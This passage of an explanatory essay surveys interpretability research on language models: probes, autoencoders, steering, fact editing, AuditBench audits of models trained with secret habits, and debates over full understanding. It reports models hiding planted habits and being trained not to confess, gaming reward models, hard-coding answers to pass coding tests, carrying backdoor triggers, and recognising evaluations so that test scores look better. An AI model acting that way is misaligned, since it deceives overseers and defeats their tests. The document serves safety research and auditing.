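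The system's probabilities were less impressive. Chen and colleagues scored them by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the failure emerged and 0 if it didn't). The system scored 0.134. About 22% of the cases were failures, so forecasting 22% every time would have scored 0.22 × 0.78, or 0.172. The system's error was about a fifth lower than that.

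Hunter and colleagues studied a more general version of the problem by training each model towards one of 24 traits and measuring the effect on the others. Some side effects were undesirable. For example, training a model to be cooperative made it more willing to comply with harmful requests. The effects of the same training on other models were the best predictor, with a rank correlation of 0.71. Instructing the same model to display the trait, which takes very little compute, gave a correlation of 0.58. When Claude Opus 5.5 predicted the effects by reasoning alone, the correlation was only about 0.35.

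All these forecasts treat the target model as a black box, whereas the distance measure of Li and colleagues uses the model's internals. The results look similar, but they can't be used to rank the methods. The distance measure predicts which prompts will go wrong after a known kind of bad training, while the forecasts predict which datasets or traits will cause trouble in the first place. The −0.73 also makes the distance measure look somewhat better than it is, because Li and colleagues chose the layer that gave the best result and averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20, which reduces the effect of exceptions.

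When Li and colleagues added a few random words or word fragments to the end of a question, the harmfulness of the answers could change enormously, and distance no longer predicted the change. They did better by fitting a new direction to the harmfulness scores, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.75. But fitting it required answers from the badly trained model, so it could not be used to forecast, before training, whether the training was a good idea.

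### Probes against autoencoders

Someone who wants to know whether a chatbot is facing a dangerous request doesn't need to understand how the network works. It is enough to find a reliable signal in the activations. A probe is a small classifier that does this. In its simplest form it multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

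A researcher collects examples of harmful and harmless requests, records the activations x, and adjusts w and b until p is high for one group and low for the other.

In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared such probes with detectors built from sparse autoencoder features. Both were used to recognise harmful intent in users' prompts, including types of prompt missing from the training examples. The simple probes worked almost perfectly. The autoencoder detectors did worse, especially on the new types, and partly because of this result the team changed its research strategy.

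A plausible reason is that an autoencoder isn't trained to detect harmful intent, so it may split harmful intent among many features or leave part of it in the reconstruction error. Feature absorption can also leave gaps. Just as the feature for words beginning with S stayed off for "short", a feature for dangerous requests might stay off for requests about poisons if poisons had their own feature. A probe, by contrast, can use whatever information is in the activations.

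The probe's success is evidence that researchers can access information inside the model, but much weaker evidence that they understand the model. They learn that information about harmful intent is present, but not how the model obtained it or whether the model uses it. A probe also has to be trained on labelled examples, so it can't help with a problem nobody has thought of. Autoencoders may still help with such problems, since Wang and colleagues used them to find the toxic persona feature without first guessing that it existed.

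Black-box methods can also detect harmful intent, because another language model can read the prompt. Probes are attractive mainly because they use activations the network already computes, so they add little computation.

### Auditing models with planted secrets

Detecting a known problem is easier than finding an unknown one. To study the harder task, researchers train a model to have a secret habit and ask people who don't know what it is to find it. In a game that Anthropic organised in 2025, the model had learned to do whatever it predicted the scoring systems used in training would reward, even when users wouldn't want it. Of the four teams, the three that had the model's weights and training data discovered this, and the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not.

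Interpretability helped, but this comparison can't show how much. The successful teams could search the training data as well as the activations, and some of that data described the behaviour they were looking for. To isolate the effect of interpretability, the organisers would have needed a team with the data but not the weights.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison in *AuditBench*. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to each have one of 14 secret habits, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each habit either with example conversations or with documents describing a fictional model that had it. They then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

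An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end of each investigation, it made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

| Extra tool | Uses activations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing raw text, with varied openings from a helper model | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with the same kind of help | No | 53.2% |
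| Continuing an answer that somebody else began, with the same kind of help | No | 51.6% |
| None (chat only) | No | 35.5% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The best black-box tools worked because they took the model out of its usual role. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. No internal tool helped expose this, but when the agent had the model write messages from imaginary users, the model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. This gave the agent the idea of testing whether such users got special treatment.

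Internal tools did help on some models. On those that were taught the habit with documents and given the weaker training against confession, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. In one group of runs, chat alone exposed a model's bias against AI regulation in one of 16 attempts, and adding a sparse autoencoder raised that to eight. With two of the black-box tools, the count was 15. On models given the stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with internal tools than with chat alone.

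The agent often failed to use the evidence a tool gave it. For a model that cheated on programming tasks by writing in the expected answers, the autoencoder identified features for the format of programming competitions. This was a good clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues think agents may make better use of such evidence as they improve, which would help internal tools in particular because their output is harder to interpret.

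AuditBench is good evidence that current internal tools don't usually beat well-designed prompting. It is weaker evidence about the dangers people worry about most, because the habits it tests came from brief training on a single topic, which may leave unusually obvious traces in both behaviour and activations. Sheshadri and colleagues also mention two results that favour access to a model's internals. In a game about models that deliberately underperform on tests, black-box access was not enough to identify them. And an AI agent that compared activations before and after narrow training inferred the subject of that training much more accurately than prompting did.

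### Changing a model by steering

Steering adds a multiple of some direction to the activations while the model runs. To remove the direction instead, a researcher subtracts however much of it is present. With activations h, and a direction d of length 1, these operations are

adding: h + αd

removing: h − (h · d)d

When concepts share neurons, removing one can make the network detect another that isn't present. This can happen in the pentagon of five features in two neurons. Suppose that only an apple is present, so the activations are (0.31, 0.95), and somebody removes the dog direction, (1, 0). This should change nothing, since there is no dog, but the activations become (0, 0.95) and the reading for a car rises from 0.31 to 0.56. That is above the network's threshold of 0.31, so it now detects a car.

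Large models have far more capacity, but interventions on them still have side effects. Wang and colleagues adjusted the strength of each intervention so that no more than 10% of the answers became incoherent. That limit was reasonable for an experiment but would be too high for a commercial chatbot. In AuditBench, models steered towards honesty confessed to faults they didn't have, which misled the investigating agent. The agent did worse with honesty steering than with no extra tool.

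A direction may also do something quite different in another model. Li and colleagues trained an open model on bad medical advice, after which it gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing the misalignment direction found in that model reduced the rate to 1.30%, but removing a direction found in a copy of the same original model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.28%. Earlier research had suggested that all misaligned models share roughly one direction, and this holds for models trained on similar kinds of advice. The directions for medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical. The directions for medical advice and insecure code were practically unrelated, with a similarity of −0.04.

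An engineer who relied on the general theory would therefore have made the model more than three times as bad. The engineer could have caught the mistake by testing the model's behaviour afterwards, which is a good reason to use internal and black-box methods together.

### Editing a fact

Knowledge editing changes the weights permanently. Suppose that a block of neurons uses a matrix of weights W to turn a pattern k, which represents the Eiffel Tower, into a pattern that represents its location. To make the model place the tower in Rome, represented by v, an engineer can replace W with

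W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (k · k).

Applied to k, the new matrix gives exactly v. For any other pattern q, the output changes by

(v − Wk) × (k · q) / (k · k).

If q has no overlap with k, the edit doesn't affect it. But if q represents another Parisian monument and overlaps with k by 30%, that monument's stored location also shifts 30% of the way to Rome. ROME, an editing method from 2022, refines the formula to reduce this damage.

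An edit that changes only its target fact can still leave the model inconsistent. The model has presumably learned many facts that depend on the tower's location, such as which river is nearby and which metro line goes there, and other weights may produce those facts. After the edit, it may say that the tower is in Rome but that the nearby river is the Seine. A database has the same problem when it stores an address in several tables, but its designers can find the copies.

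Successfully editing a fact in a network is also poor evidence that somebody has found where the network stored it. In 2023, researchers at the University of North Carolina and Google found that locating a fact was little help in deciding which layer to edit. They could often change the model's answer by editing a layer other than the one where their tracing method placed the fact.

Developers have more effective ways to repair behaviour that require no knowledge of features. OpenAI dealt with its flattering version of GPT-4o by going back to the previous version, and 35 steps of ordinary training nearly eliminated emergent misalignment. But it is hard to know whether such repairs have worked in every situation. Hunter and colleagues note that when Betley's group trained a model to write insecure code only after a certain trigger, the model was misaligned only when the trigger was present.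 A developer who didn't know the trigger could easily conclude that this model was fine.

### Reading activations as words

Anthropic published three studies in 2026 that try to make activations easier to read. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, released in July, introduces a method called the Jacobian lens. The method finds the concepts a model is "poised to verbalize", even if they never appear in its answer (Bownds, 2026, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*).

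The method measures how a small change in the activations would affect what the model later writes, averaged over many contexts. In a simplified version, let s be the score that the model later gives to some word. The direction for that word is

g = average over contexts of ∂s/∂h,

and a larger value of g · h means that the model is more disposed to use the word. An older tool, the logit lens, treats the activations in a middle layer as if they had already reached the final one. The Jacobian lens instead takes account of what the remaining layers normally do to them.

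Averaging across contexts is also a weakness. Suppose raising one activation by 0.1 raises the score for "rabbit" by 0.3 in one context and by 0.1 in another. The rates are 3 and 1, so their average of 2 is wrong in both contexts.

The researchers compare the concepts they found with a "global workspace". In neuroscience, global workspace theory holds that a small part of what the brain processes becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning while the rest stays automatic. According to Bownds, the concepts met all five of the paper's criteria for such a workspace. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes comments from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the theory. *J-Space*, an article that reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the results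 don't settle whether Claude has experiences.

If the comparison is right, the lens could also miss hidden dangers. It shows what a model could easily put into words, but most of the processing would happen outside the workspace, and that could include harmful habits as automatic as keeping one's balance.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a more direct approach, which translates activations into a paragraph of English and then turns the paragraph back into activations. The closer the reconstructed activations are to the originals, the more information the paragraph must have preserved. The method does not require anyone to supply correct descriptions, which are unknown.

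The main test resembled AuditBench. AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, and according to the abstract, agents with the new tool did better than agents with the alternatives. They could succeed without the model's training data, which the successful teams in Anthropic's 2025 game had been able to search. This is the clearest case so far of a tool for reading activations improving an investigation.

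The paragraphs can still be misleading, because training rewards accurate reconstruction, and a description can help with that without being true in every detail. If the half that reads the paragraph has learned that "a nervous sailor" usually accompanies a certain pattern, the half that writes it can mention a sailor when the text contains none. The researchers therefore checked their findings with independent methods, as an engineer would check a new instrument.

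Dubach reports in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* that the tool found signs of Claude recognising an evaluation on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. The figure was under 1% in real conversations with users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data. Claude usually didn't mention its suspicion. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, black-box test results will be too optimistic, and no one could tell by reading the model's answers.

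A model may recognise a test without behaving differently, however. To check whether recognition affects behaviour, researchers can suppress it and repeat the test. Anthropic did this before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common when it suppressed internal representations connected with being tested. Anthropic still released the model, but the experiment provided evidence about the reliability of its tests that the scores alone could not.

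The third study, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), also examined Sonnet 4.5. It investigated why language models sometimes seem to react emotionally, and found internal representations of emotion concepts and examined their connection with behaviour that matters for safety. A model needs some representation of fear to write a convincing frightened character, so finding one is unsurprising and is little evidence about whether the model feels anything. The representation is useful if it helps predict when the model will do something it shouldn't. Here too, a developer would want to know whether reading the representation predicts this better than reading the conversation.

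### Whether anyone can show that a behaviour is absent

No internal method has shown that a large model lacks a dangerous behaviour. The results above are all about finding something.

Ordinary testing can put a bound on how often a model fails. If a model passes all of 3,000 tests drawn at random from one kind of input, its developers can be about 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one in 1,000 inputs of that kind, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The bound does not apply to other kinds of input, such as those that contain a secret trigger.

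Examining a network's internals could in principle cover inputs that nobody has tried. But researchers would need to know every mechanism that could produce the behaviour, and show that no input in the range activates any of them. A low reading for the toxic persona rules out one mechanism at most, and even that is uncertain because the directions for medical advice and insecure code had so little in common.

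AuditBench doesn't measure how well auditors could do this either. All 56 models had a secret habit, so an agent never had the chance to declare a model clean. It could also make nine wrong guesses without penalty. On a real model, where there may be nothing to find, an auditor with ten suspicions would have to decide which to believe. To measure this, the benchmark would need to include models without a planted habit.

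Researchers can also ask a model about its own reasoning. Barez and colleagues report that models trained to disclose hidden objectives can do so with high accuracy, but they caution that self-reports alone can't establish the absence of deceptive reasoning. A report might be deliberately false, or the model might have no access to the relevant part of its own processing. They recommend checking such reports by intervention. If a model reports relying on some information, changing that information inside the network should change the answer. This is a good way to test a report that something is present, but researchers have nothing to intervene on when the report is that something is absent.

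The best results on large models can now be compared with the engineering cases:

| Test | Best result from looking inside | Distance from the engineering case |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Distance from the training data predicts which groups of prompts will draw more harmful answers | Airbus predicted the load that broke a wing to within 3%; this method gives only a ranking, and random extra words defeat it |
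| Explanation | Adding the toxic persona feature causes misalignment, and subtracting it reduces misalignment | Fairly close to the Comet inquiry in reproducing a cause, but the explanation doesn't cover the effect of data format |
| Targeted change | Removing a model's own misalignment direction cuts bad answers from 4.48% to 1.30% | Airbus could strengthen a known weak point; here a direction from a closely related model made things worse, and ordinary retraining often works better |
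| Bound | None for a large model | Nothing comparable to a wing's ultimate load |

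## Whether the findings add up to an understanding of the whole network

Nobody has shown that a large model lacks a dangerous behaviour, partly because researchers have explained so little of any large model. Some researchers think the existing explanations are the first parts of a complete account and that they should keep adding to them. Others expect the explanations to stay separate however many there are. Both camps accept the fourth premise of the argument for a lasting gap, that the explained parts do not yet amount to an understanding of the whole.

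### The case that the parts will add up

The optimists' argument goes roughly like this.

1. Trained networks have a regular internal structure.
2. Similar parts appear in different networks.
3. Each part that researchers explain limits what the neighbouring parts could be doing.
4. Other sciences began with scattered findings and later unified them.

Therefore research of the present kind can lead to an understanding of whole networks.

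Much of the evidence for structure comes from image networks. Olah, who worked on *Zoom In* and is now at Anthropic, compares a network's weights to a compiled program in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*. A compiled program is the machine instructions that a computer runs, and it ordinarily has source code that people can read. Olah wants to write source code for networks after they are trained, since they never had any.

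A weight looks meaningless until somebody knows what it connects. In InceptionV1, one neuron detects a dog's head facing right, and another detects a head joined to a neck. The first excites the second only when the head is on the correct side. The car detector responds to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. Olah treats the labels on neurons as variable names and the weights as the program's instructions. His team found curve detectors in every vision model it examined, and understood them well enough to rewrite the whole circuit from scratch. This is a demanding test because it takes more than a vague idea of what a circuit does to rebuild it.

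One worry is that researchers notice the orderly parts of a network first. Olah says that he has a handful of examples and that there is a lot nobody understands. He expects reverse-engineering an interesting network to be harder than reverse-engineering the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, but he considers it extremely difficult rather than impossible.

Networks with similar parts can still use different methods. The Clock and Pizza networks both put numbers on circles but added them differently. Hendrycks and Hiscott's AI Frontiers article describes a 2023 study in which Google DeepMind researchers spent months on one task in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They found a group of components that seemed responsible, but these did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. By contrast, the feature that Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add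 numbers ending in 6 and 9 also appeared in journal citations, where it did the same job. Nobody knows what proportion of parts keep working in new contexts.

The induction head is the best example of a small part that explains something about the whole network. If a text has mentioned Marie Curie and the word "Marie" comes up again, an induction head finds the earlier "Marie" and makes the word that followed it, "Curie", more likely. According to Olah, the loss curve of every transformer he has seen has a visible bump at the point in training when these heads form, provided that the network has enough layers for them. There is also a departure from the scaling law between models that are too small to have induction heads and models that have them. People had plotted those loss curves without knowing about any such mechanism, and a few attention heads turned out to explain the bump. The rest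 of the curve has no explanation of this kind.

### How one explanation helps with the next

Cammarata is optimistic mainly because he thinks understanding compounds. In a passage that thezvi quotes, he compares a network to a jigsaw or a crossword, in which each answer restricts the others. He also thinks that networks learn by a single principle, so nobody needs to untangle them first, and that ordinary research on them now goes much better than most people expect. He speculates that studying a network's own parts might be most of what the field needs.

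Labels could compound, with the first ones in a network hard to get right and later ones easy. Suppose a neuron responds to stories about the *Titanic*, and a researcher thinks "voyages" and "disasters" are equally likely to be what it mainly detects. The researcher already knows that one of the neurons feeding it detects ports, and a port neuron is, say, three times as likely to feed a voyage neuron as a disaster neuron. The chance of "voyages" rises from 50% to 75%. With four such inputs, the odds are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 81 to 1, and the chance is nearly 99%.

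The calculation assumes that the labels on the neighbours are correct. If they are wrong in a consistent way, the odds multiply just as fast in favour of the wrong answer. Similarly, a crossword solver can fill in a corner where everything fits and half of it is wrong. The solver can find the mistakes by checking the clues, which don't depend on the crossing words. The equivalent check for a network is an experiment, such as changing the neuron's value and testing a prediction about the output.

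Cammarata concludes from compounding that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the part that people care about. A team that searches for "deception" is looking for something that probably consists of many smaller parts with no obvious names. This would explain why searches for single safety-relevant features have had such mixed results. He would map everything first and then look at the region of interest. With this approach, the payoff might come only after an enormous amount of labelling, and his audits don't show whether the last tenth of a map is easier to fill in than the first.

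Other specialists were less excited than the public reaction suggested. thezvi quotes an observer who noticed that OpenAI staff outside interpretability were ecstatic about the essay, while interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, thought it was "fine". thezvi thinks the essay is an important update about how models form and work, but that it doesn't show that anyone will soon solve interpretability.

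### Fifty labels

Compounding matters because small errors add up quickly. Suppose that a behaviour depends on 50 parts doing different jobs, and that each label is right with a probability of 0.95. If errors are independent, the chance that all 50 labels are right is

0.95⁵⁰ = 0.077,

or about 8%. A researcher could be right about nearly every part and still almost certainly have something wrong in the overall account.

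Redundancy can greatly change the result. Suppose the network uses two neurons for each job, researchers label them separately, and one correct label is enough to understand the job. The chance that both labels are wrong is 0.05², or 0.0025, so the chance of understanding all 50 jobs is 0.9975⁵⁰, or 88%. This assumes that when two labels conflict, researchers can tell which one is correct.

If wrong labels conflict with neighbouring labels, researchers can also use those conflicts to find errors. Correcting 90% of the wrong labels would reduce the error rate from 5% to 0.5%. The probability that all 50 labels are right would then be 0.995⁵⁰, or 78%.

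Both improvements depend on the errors being independent. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a 2021 study of BERT, a Google language model, in which a neuron seemed to have a clear meaning until the researchers tried a different collection of text and found another pattern. Someone who labelled two neurons from the same misleading text could get both wrong for the same reason. If this happens for 2% of the jobs, while each label is still wrong 5% of the time overall, the chance of getting all 50 jobs right drops from 88% to 35%.

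| Assumption | Chance of understanding all 50 jobs |
|---|---|
| One label per job, with independent errors | 8% |
| Two labels per job, with independent errors | 88% |
| Two labels per job, with a shared error in 2% of jobs | 35% |
| One label per job, with 90% of errors caught by checks | 78% |

At any fixed error rate, the chance of labelling every part correctly falls towards zero as the network grows. If checks catch 90% of errors, the chance that every label is right for a behaviour that depends on 1,000 parts is only 0.7%. For an even chance of getting all 1,000 right, researchers could mislabel only about one part in 1,400. The jigsaw argument therefore requires both that parts constrain one another and that the checks get better as the map grows. They may, since later parts have more known neighbours, but nobody has measured whether they do.

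A few wrong labels may not matter when many neurons each add a little to a score. With 50 such neurons, two or three bad labels barely affect a forecast of the total. But if each step feeds the next, a single bad label can make the whole explanation wrong. Redundancy makes a behaviour easier for engineers to predict from incomplete knowledge, but harder to remove, because the network can still produce it by another route.

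### What steam engines and a games chip suggest

Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional and works at OpenAI, supports the fourth premise with the history of steam engines, which people used and improved long before they had a theory of them. He allows that Cammarata could be wrong, or could be right about neurons but wrong about what follows from his claim about them. Ball wrote in 2024 that networks might never be explainable in a way that satisfies human reason, and he quotes Olah's worry that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

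The history is selective, because people remember the scattered findings that grew into sciences and forget the ones that didn't. In the early 1800s phrenologists assigned dozens of mental faculties to regions of the skull, and their map never led to an understanding of the mind. Thermodynamics came from general quantities, such as heat and temperature, that apply to engines of any design, rather than from a catalogue of valves and pistons. If the understanding of networks develops the same way, the unifying idea may come from something like the theory of training that Simon and his colleagues hope for, with the catalogue of neurons as useful background.

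Ball thinks interpretability has one large advantage over biology, which is complete information. In Mounk's interview *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, the computer scientist David Bau says that neuroscientists can spend five years on a handful of neurons, whereas researchers in his field can read billions of signals within minutes. The hard part is making sense of the signals, and Bau wants to know what information a pattern of activations contains and what the network uses it for.

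*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested whether complete data would be enough to understand a system. Many neuroscientists believe that a shortage of data is their main problem, but nobody can check their conclusions about the brain against a known answer. Jonas and Kording therefore applied popular neuroscience methods to a chip that engineers understand at every level, the MOS 6502, which ran early home computers and games consoles. They simulated the chip running the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and treated these games as its behaviour.

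In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Jonas and Kording disabled a chip's transistors one at a time as it ran three video games, much as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to a small area of the brain. Some transistors proved essential to one game but not to the other two. Each transistor is only a switch in some general component, such as the circuit that adds numbers, and one game happened to need it in a way that the others did not, so it would be misleading to call one a "*Donkey Kong* transistor". Other methods also found real patterns in the chip's activity, but none of them recovered how the chip organises its work.

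Optimists can't answer this by saying that researchers can read and change every value in a network, since Jonas and Kording could do the same with their chip. A better reply is that a transistor's state has no fixed connection to anything in a game, whereas many neurons in a trained network respond to recognisable things, such as curves or places in Colorado. Interpretability researchers have also done much more than disable parts. In the network that adds on a circle, they recovered the algorithm and predicted the effects of several different interventions. The chip is a fair warning about weaker claims, in which somebody switches off a component, sees a behaviour fail, and names the component after the behaviour.

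The study also gives optimists some comfort. The chip had an excellent explanation in terms of instructions, stored numbers and arithmetic, but the methods didn't find it. So an explanation may exist even when a set of tools fails to find one.

### The case that the findings will stay fragments

The sceptics' argument has four premises too.

1. A network's behaviour can depend on combinations of parts that look harmless separately.
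2. The part of a network that researchers have not explained may contain what matters most.
3. A complex system may have no description short enough for people to use.
4. Understanding a mechanism need not make a system safe.

Therefore a growing collection of explained parts may never amount to the kind of understanding that engineers have.

Neel Nanda gives a deliberately silly example in Hindustan Times, in which neurons for pointed objects and socks could together serve a plan for world takeover. No one could check every combination of neurons even in GPT-2 XL, a small model by current standards, because its 307,200 neurons form about 47 billion pairs and nearly 5 quadrillion groups of three.

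However, nearly all of those combinations do nothing. Two neurons matter as a pair only if something later in the network responds to the pair. If a later neuron does, it has its own function, which a researcher can find and label. In the XOR network, researchers don't need to list combinations of hidden neurons, because one output neuron shows how they combine. Cammarata used the same test when he withdrew his example of superposition, since nothing later in the network responded to the supposed combination.

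This reply works when the combination has an effect in one place, but the effect could also be spread across many neurons. Suppose an AI agent takes a forbidden action whenever some score is above 5, and 60 active neurons each add 0.1 to it, for a total of 6. If a researcher removes any one of them, the score is 5.9 and the agent still acts. Testing the neurons one at a time would therefore suggest that none of the 60 matters. The researcher has to remove ten together to lower the score to 5 and stop the action.

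Hendrycks and Hiscott think networks usually work this way. They recommend a top-down approach called representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons and strengthens or weakens them, without determining what each neuron contributes. In the example, a method that measured the total score would detect the danger immediately. As evidence for their view, they cite models that largely keep their overall behaviour even when entire layers are removed. A list with 90% of the neurons labelled could still miss the 60 in the example. Nanda's argument is therefore a much stronger objection to listing single neurons than to looking inside networks at all.

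### What the unexplained part might contain

Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, warned researchers who can account for most of a network against treating the rest as noise. Autoencoders were the main tool at the time, and putting the best of them into a single layer usually reduced a model's performance to about that of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Tracing a circuit requires readable substitutes in several layers at once. If each substitute cut the equivalent compute to a tenth and the losses multiplied, three of them would cut it to a thousandth.

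Nanda's team at Google DeepMind found that larger autoencoders picked up concepts that smaller ones had left in the reconstruction error, so at least some of that error is real content. The team's impression is that networks have a legible structure, which accounts for the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. Nearly all of researchers' successes have been with the legible structure, and they have made little progress on the tail.

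Newer evidence supports the optimists. Tigges and colleagues ranked each neuron's activations by value and found that the top 3% and the bottom 3% have most of the influence. The stronger an activation is, the better a short description predicts it. On this account, the many activations left unexplained have little effect. That is true on average, but Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that both the performance and the danger lie in edge cases, which a simplified account of a network leaves out first. Olah similarly said that until researchers resolve superposition, unknown behaviours could always appear suddenly.

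### Whether a short description exists

The weights of a leading model take up terabytes. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could compress them a billionfold, into a paragraph of about a kilobyte. If that were possible, they say, developers could presumably have built a far smaller model to begin with. They quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for deciding whether a picture contains a pedestrian, people would have solved the problem long ago. People can't explain all their own choices either. For example, a driver often can't say why she chose one parking space over the one beside it.

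A short description of a network could be right about most of its concepts and still often fail in practice, because the exceptions might be the concepts the network uses most. In English, for example, adding -ed forms the past tense of thousands of verbs, but many of the most common verbs, including be, have, do, say and go, are irregular. A person who knew only the rule would make mistakes in almost every conversation.

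The engineering standard doesn't require an explanation to fit in a paragraph, and it lets specialists divide the work of understanding. A large file can also be organised on a simple principle, as a telephone directory is. A model may need terabytes mostly because it stores so many facts, yet look them up in a few ways that people can describe. Hinton's point is about inventing the rules beforehand, which is harder than recognising them in a network that already works. Olah's colleagues, for example, were able to write InceptionV1's curve detectors themselves after the network had learned them, though nobody could have done so in advance.

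A network might have a good explanation for each input but none that covers all inputs together. For any fixed pattern of on and off neurons, a network made only of ReLU neurons computes a weighted sum, which is easy to analyse. In the counting network, the output is s for one pattern and 2 − s for another, and a reader can keep both in mind. But twenty hidden neurons allow up to about a million (2²⁰) patterns, and three hundred allow more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Even with a complete explanation for each pattern, nobody would understand the network unless large groups of patterns had something in common. In the rotation method, for example, one formula covered all 12,769 pairs of numbers.

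*The limited upside of interpretability* suggests that an advanced AI system interacting with its environment may be computationally irreducible, meaning that the quickest way to find out what it will do is to run it. Some calculations have shortcuts. To find the day of the week 1,000 days from now, a person can divide 1,000 by 7 and count forward by the remainder, 6. No one knows a shortcut for some other processes, including some very simple programs. If an AI agent is like that, detailed knowledge of its activations wouldn't let anyone predict what it will do any sooner than they could find out by watching it.

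This is a reasonable argument against exact forecasts, but it doesn't rule out meeting the rest of the standard. The essay accepts that coarse models have a realistic chance of making reliable predictions, as they do for the weather. We can also bound a system's behavior without forecasting it, as with the household fuse.

### Understanding and safety

According to IBTimes UK, Eliezer Yudkowsky didn't accept the conclusions of Cammarata's essay and answered it with a parable. thezvi thinks the essay made him only slightly less pessimistic about the chance of disaster.

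Yudkowsky does not dismiss interpretability. In If Anyone Builds It, he recalls applauding hard after a demonstration. A language model had produced the false statement that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. The researchers looked for strong activations around the word "bigger" and found ones connected with the 9/11 attacks, dates and Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When they suppressed those activations, the model gave the right answer. The demonstration did well on two of the four tests, because the researchers identified a cause of the error and corrected the error by removing that cause.

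Even an impressive result of this kind may not make AI much safer. The tank test showed why the Comets had burst, but the remaining Comets were just as dangerous until engineers rebuilt them. In a network, fixing a fault may be harder than finding it. If researchers found and removed the mechanism behind a model's deception, but training continued to reward deceptive answers, the model could acquire another one. Ball is more hopeful and imagines developers weakening the undesirable parts of a model while strengthening the good ones. Results from steering so far suggest that this would take a lot of checking.

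The premise is true, but it doesn't help to show that the findings will remain fragments, because even a complete understanding could fail to make a system safe. The premise is relevant to whether interpretability deserves so much of the money and attention available for AI safety, which is really what Hendrycks and Hiscott are asking. They wrote in May 2025 that the returns had been "roughly nonexistent". That was harsh at the time, and it has been harder to defend since 2026, when tools for reading activations improved an audit of a misaligned model.

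### Why aim at full understanding

Leo Gao of OpenAI thinks researchers should keep trying to understand networks completely, though he admits this may be impossible. He speaks for himself, not for OpenAI's whole interpretability team. His argument does not depend on current methods being close to success.

Gao's first reason is that a model that cooperates sincerely and one that is scheming, or hiding its real aims until it can act on them, could behave identically in every test. Gao compares black-box methods, which examine a model only from outside, to debugging a program by adding lines that print a few values. Each run gives a small clue, and the clues together can be misleading. A debugger, which pauses the program and shows its state, can reveal at once that the programmer had been making several wrong assumptions.

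Gao also expects future AI systems to be very different from present ones, so he wants knowledge that will carry over to them. People sometimes fix broken software by changing settings until it works again, without knowing when it will next break. Developers who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when a new model no longer meets the conditions the method depends on. Gao thinks many current methods are certain to fail at some point, and that their users are hoping they last long enough.

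Gao says that the research programme has surprisingly good ways to measure progress toward such a distant goal, because every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of an explanation that anyone can devise. Researchers use weaker tests for now and can move to stricter ones. He would like to see a fully readable version of GPT-1, the first model in OpenAI's GPT series, and expects that it would teach researchers a lot about how to produce a readable GPT-2. He complains that the field gives too little credit for explaining a familiar behaviour more rigorously, since the result looks no more impressive than the earlier one.

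Critics have asked what full understanding would mean, since no person could hold all the details of a large model in mind. A more modest aim is that a person with enough time could answer any particular question about the model. But to be certain of an answer, that person would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network changes it, which requires knowledge of the whole network. This is also a problem in practice, because networks often compensate when a researcher removes a part. If Gao settles for answers that are merely much more reliable than those from black-box tests, his goal begins to resemble the one his opponents recommend.

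### Google DeepMind's pragmatic position

Nanda's team once shared the goal of reverse-engineering networks completely. It now picks a problem that matters for the safety of future AI, finds a measurable "proxy task" that stands in for that problem, and uses whatever method works. A proxy task is good only if success on it would make the researchers believe they had made progress on the real problem.

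The team learned this from its own work on autoencoders. For much of 2024 it measured how accurately autoencoders reconstructed activations. It made progress on that measure, but no one knew how much the progress mattered or how small the error needed to be. The researchers learned much more when they tested autoencoders on specific tasks, such as recognising harmful requests, and found that simple probes did better. They still recommend autoencoders for discovering things that nobody thought to look for.

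Their favourite example of the new approach is the experiment in which Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, and it rose to about 8% when researchers subtracted a direction connected with that recognition. The researchers didn't need an account of the whole network to discover that a safety test had stopped working. The direction might also have contained some concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused some of the 8%, though the team thinks this is unlikely.

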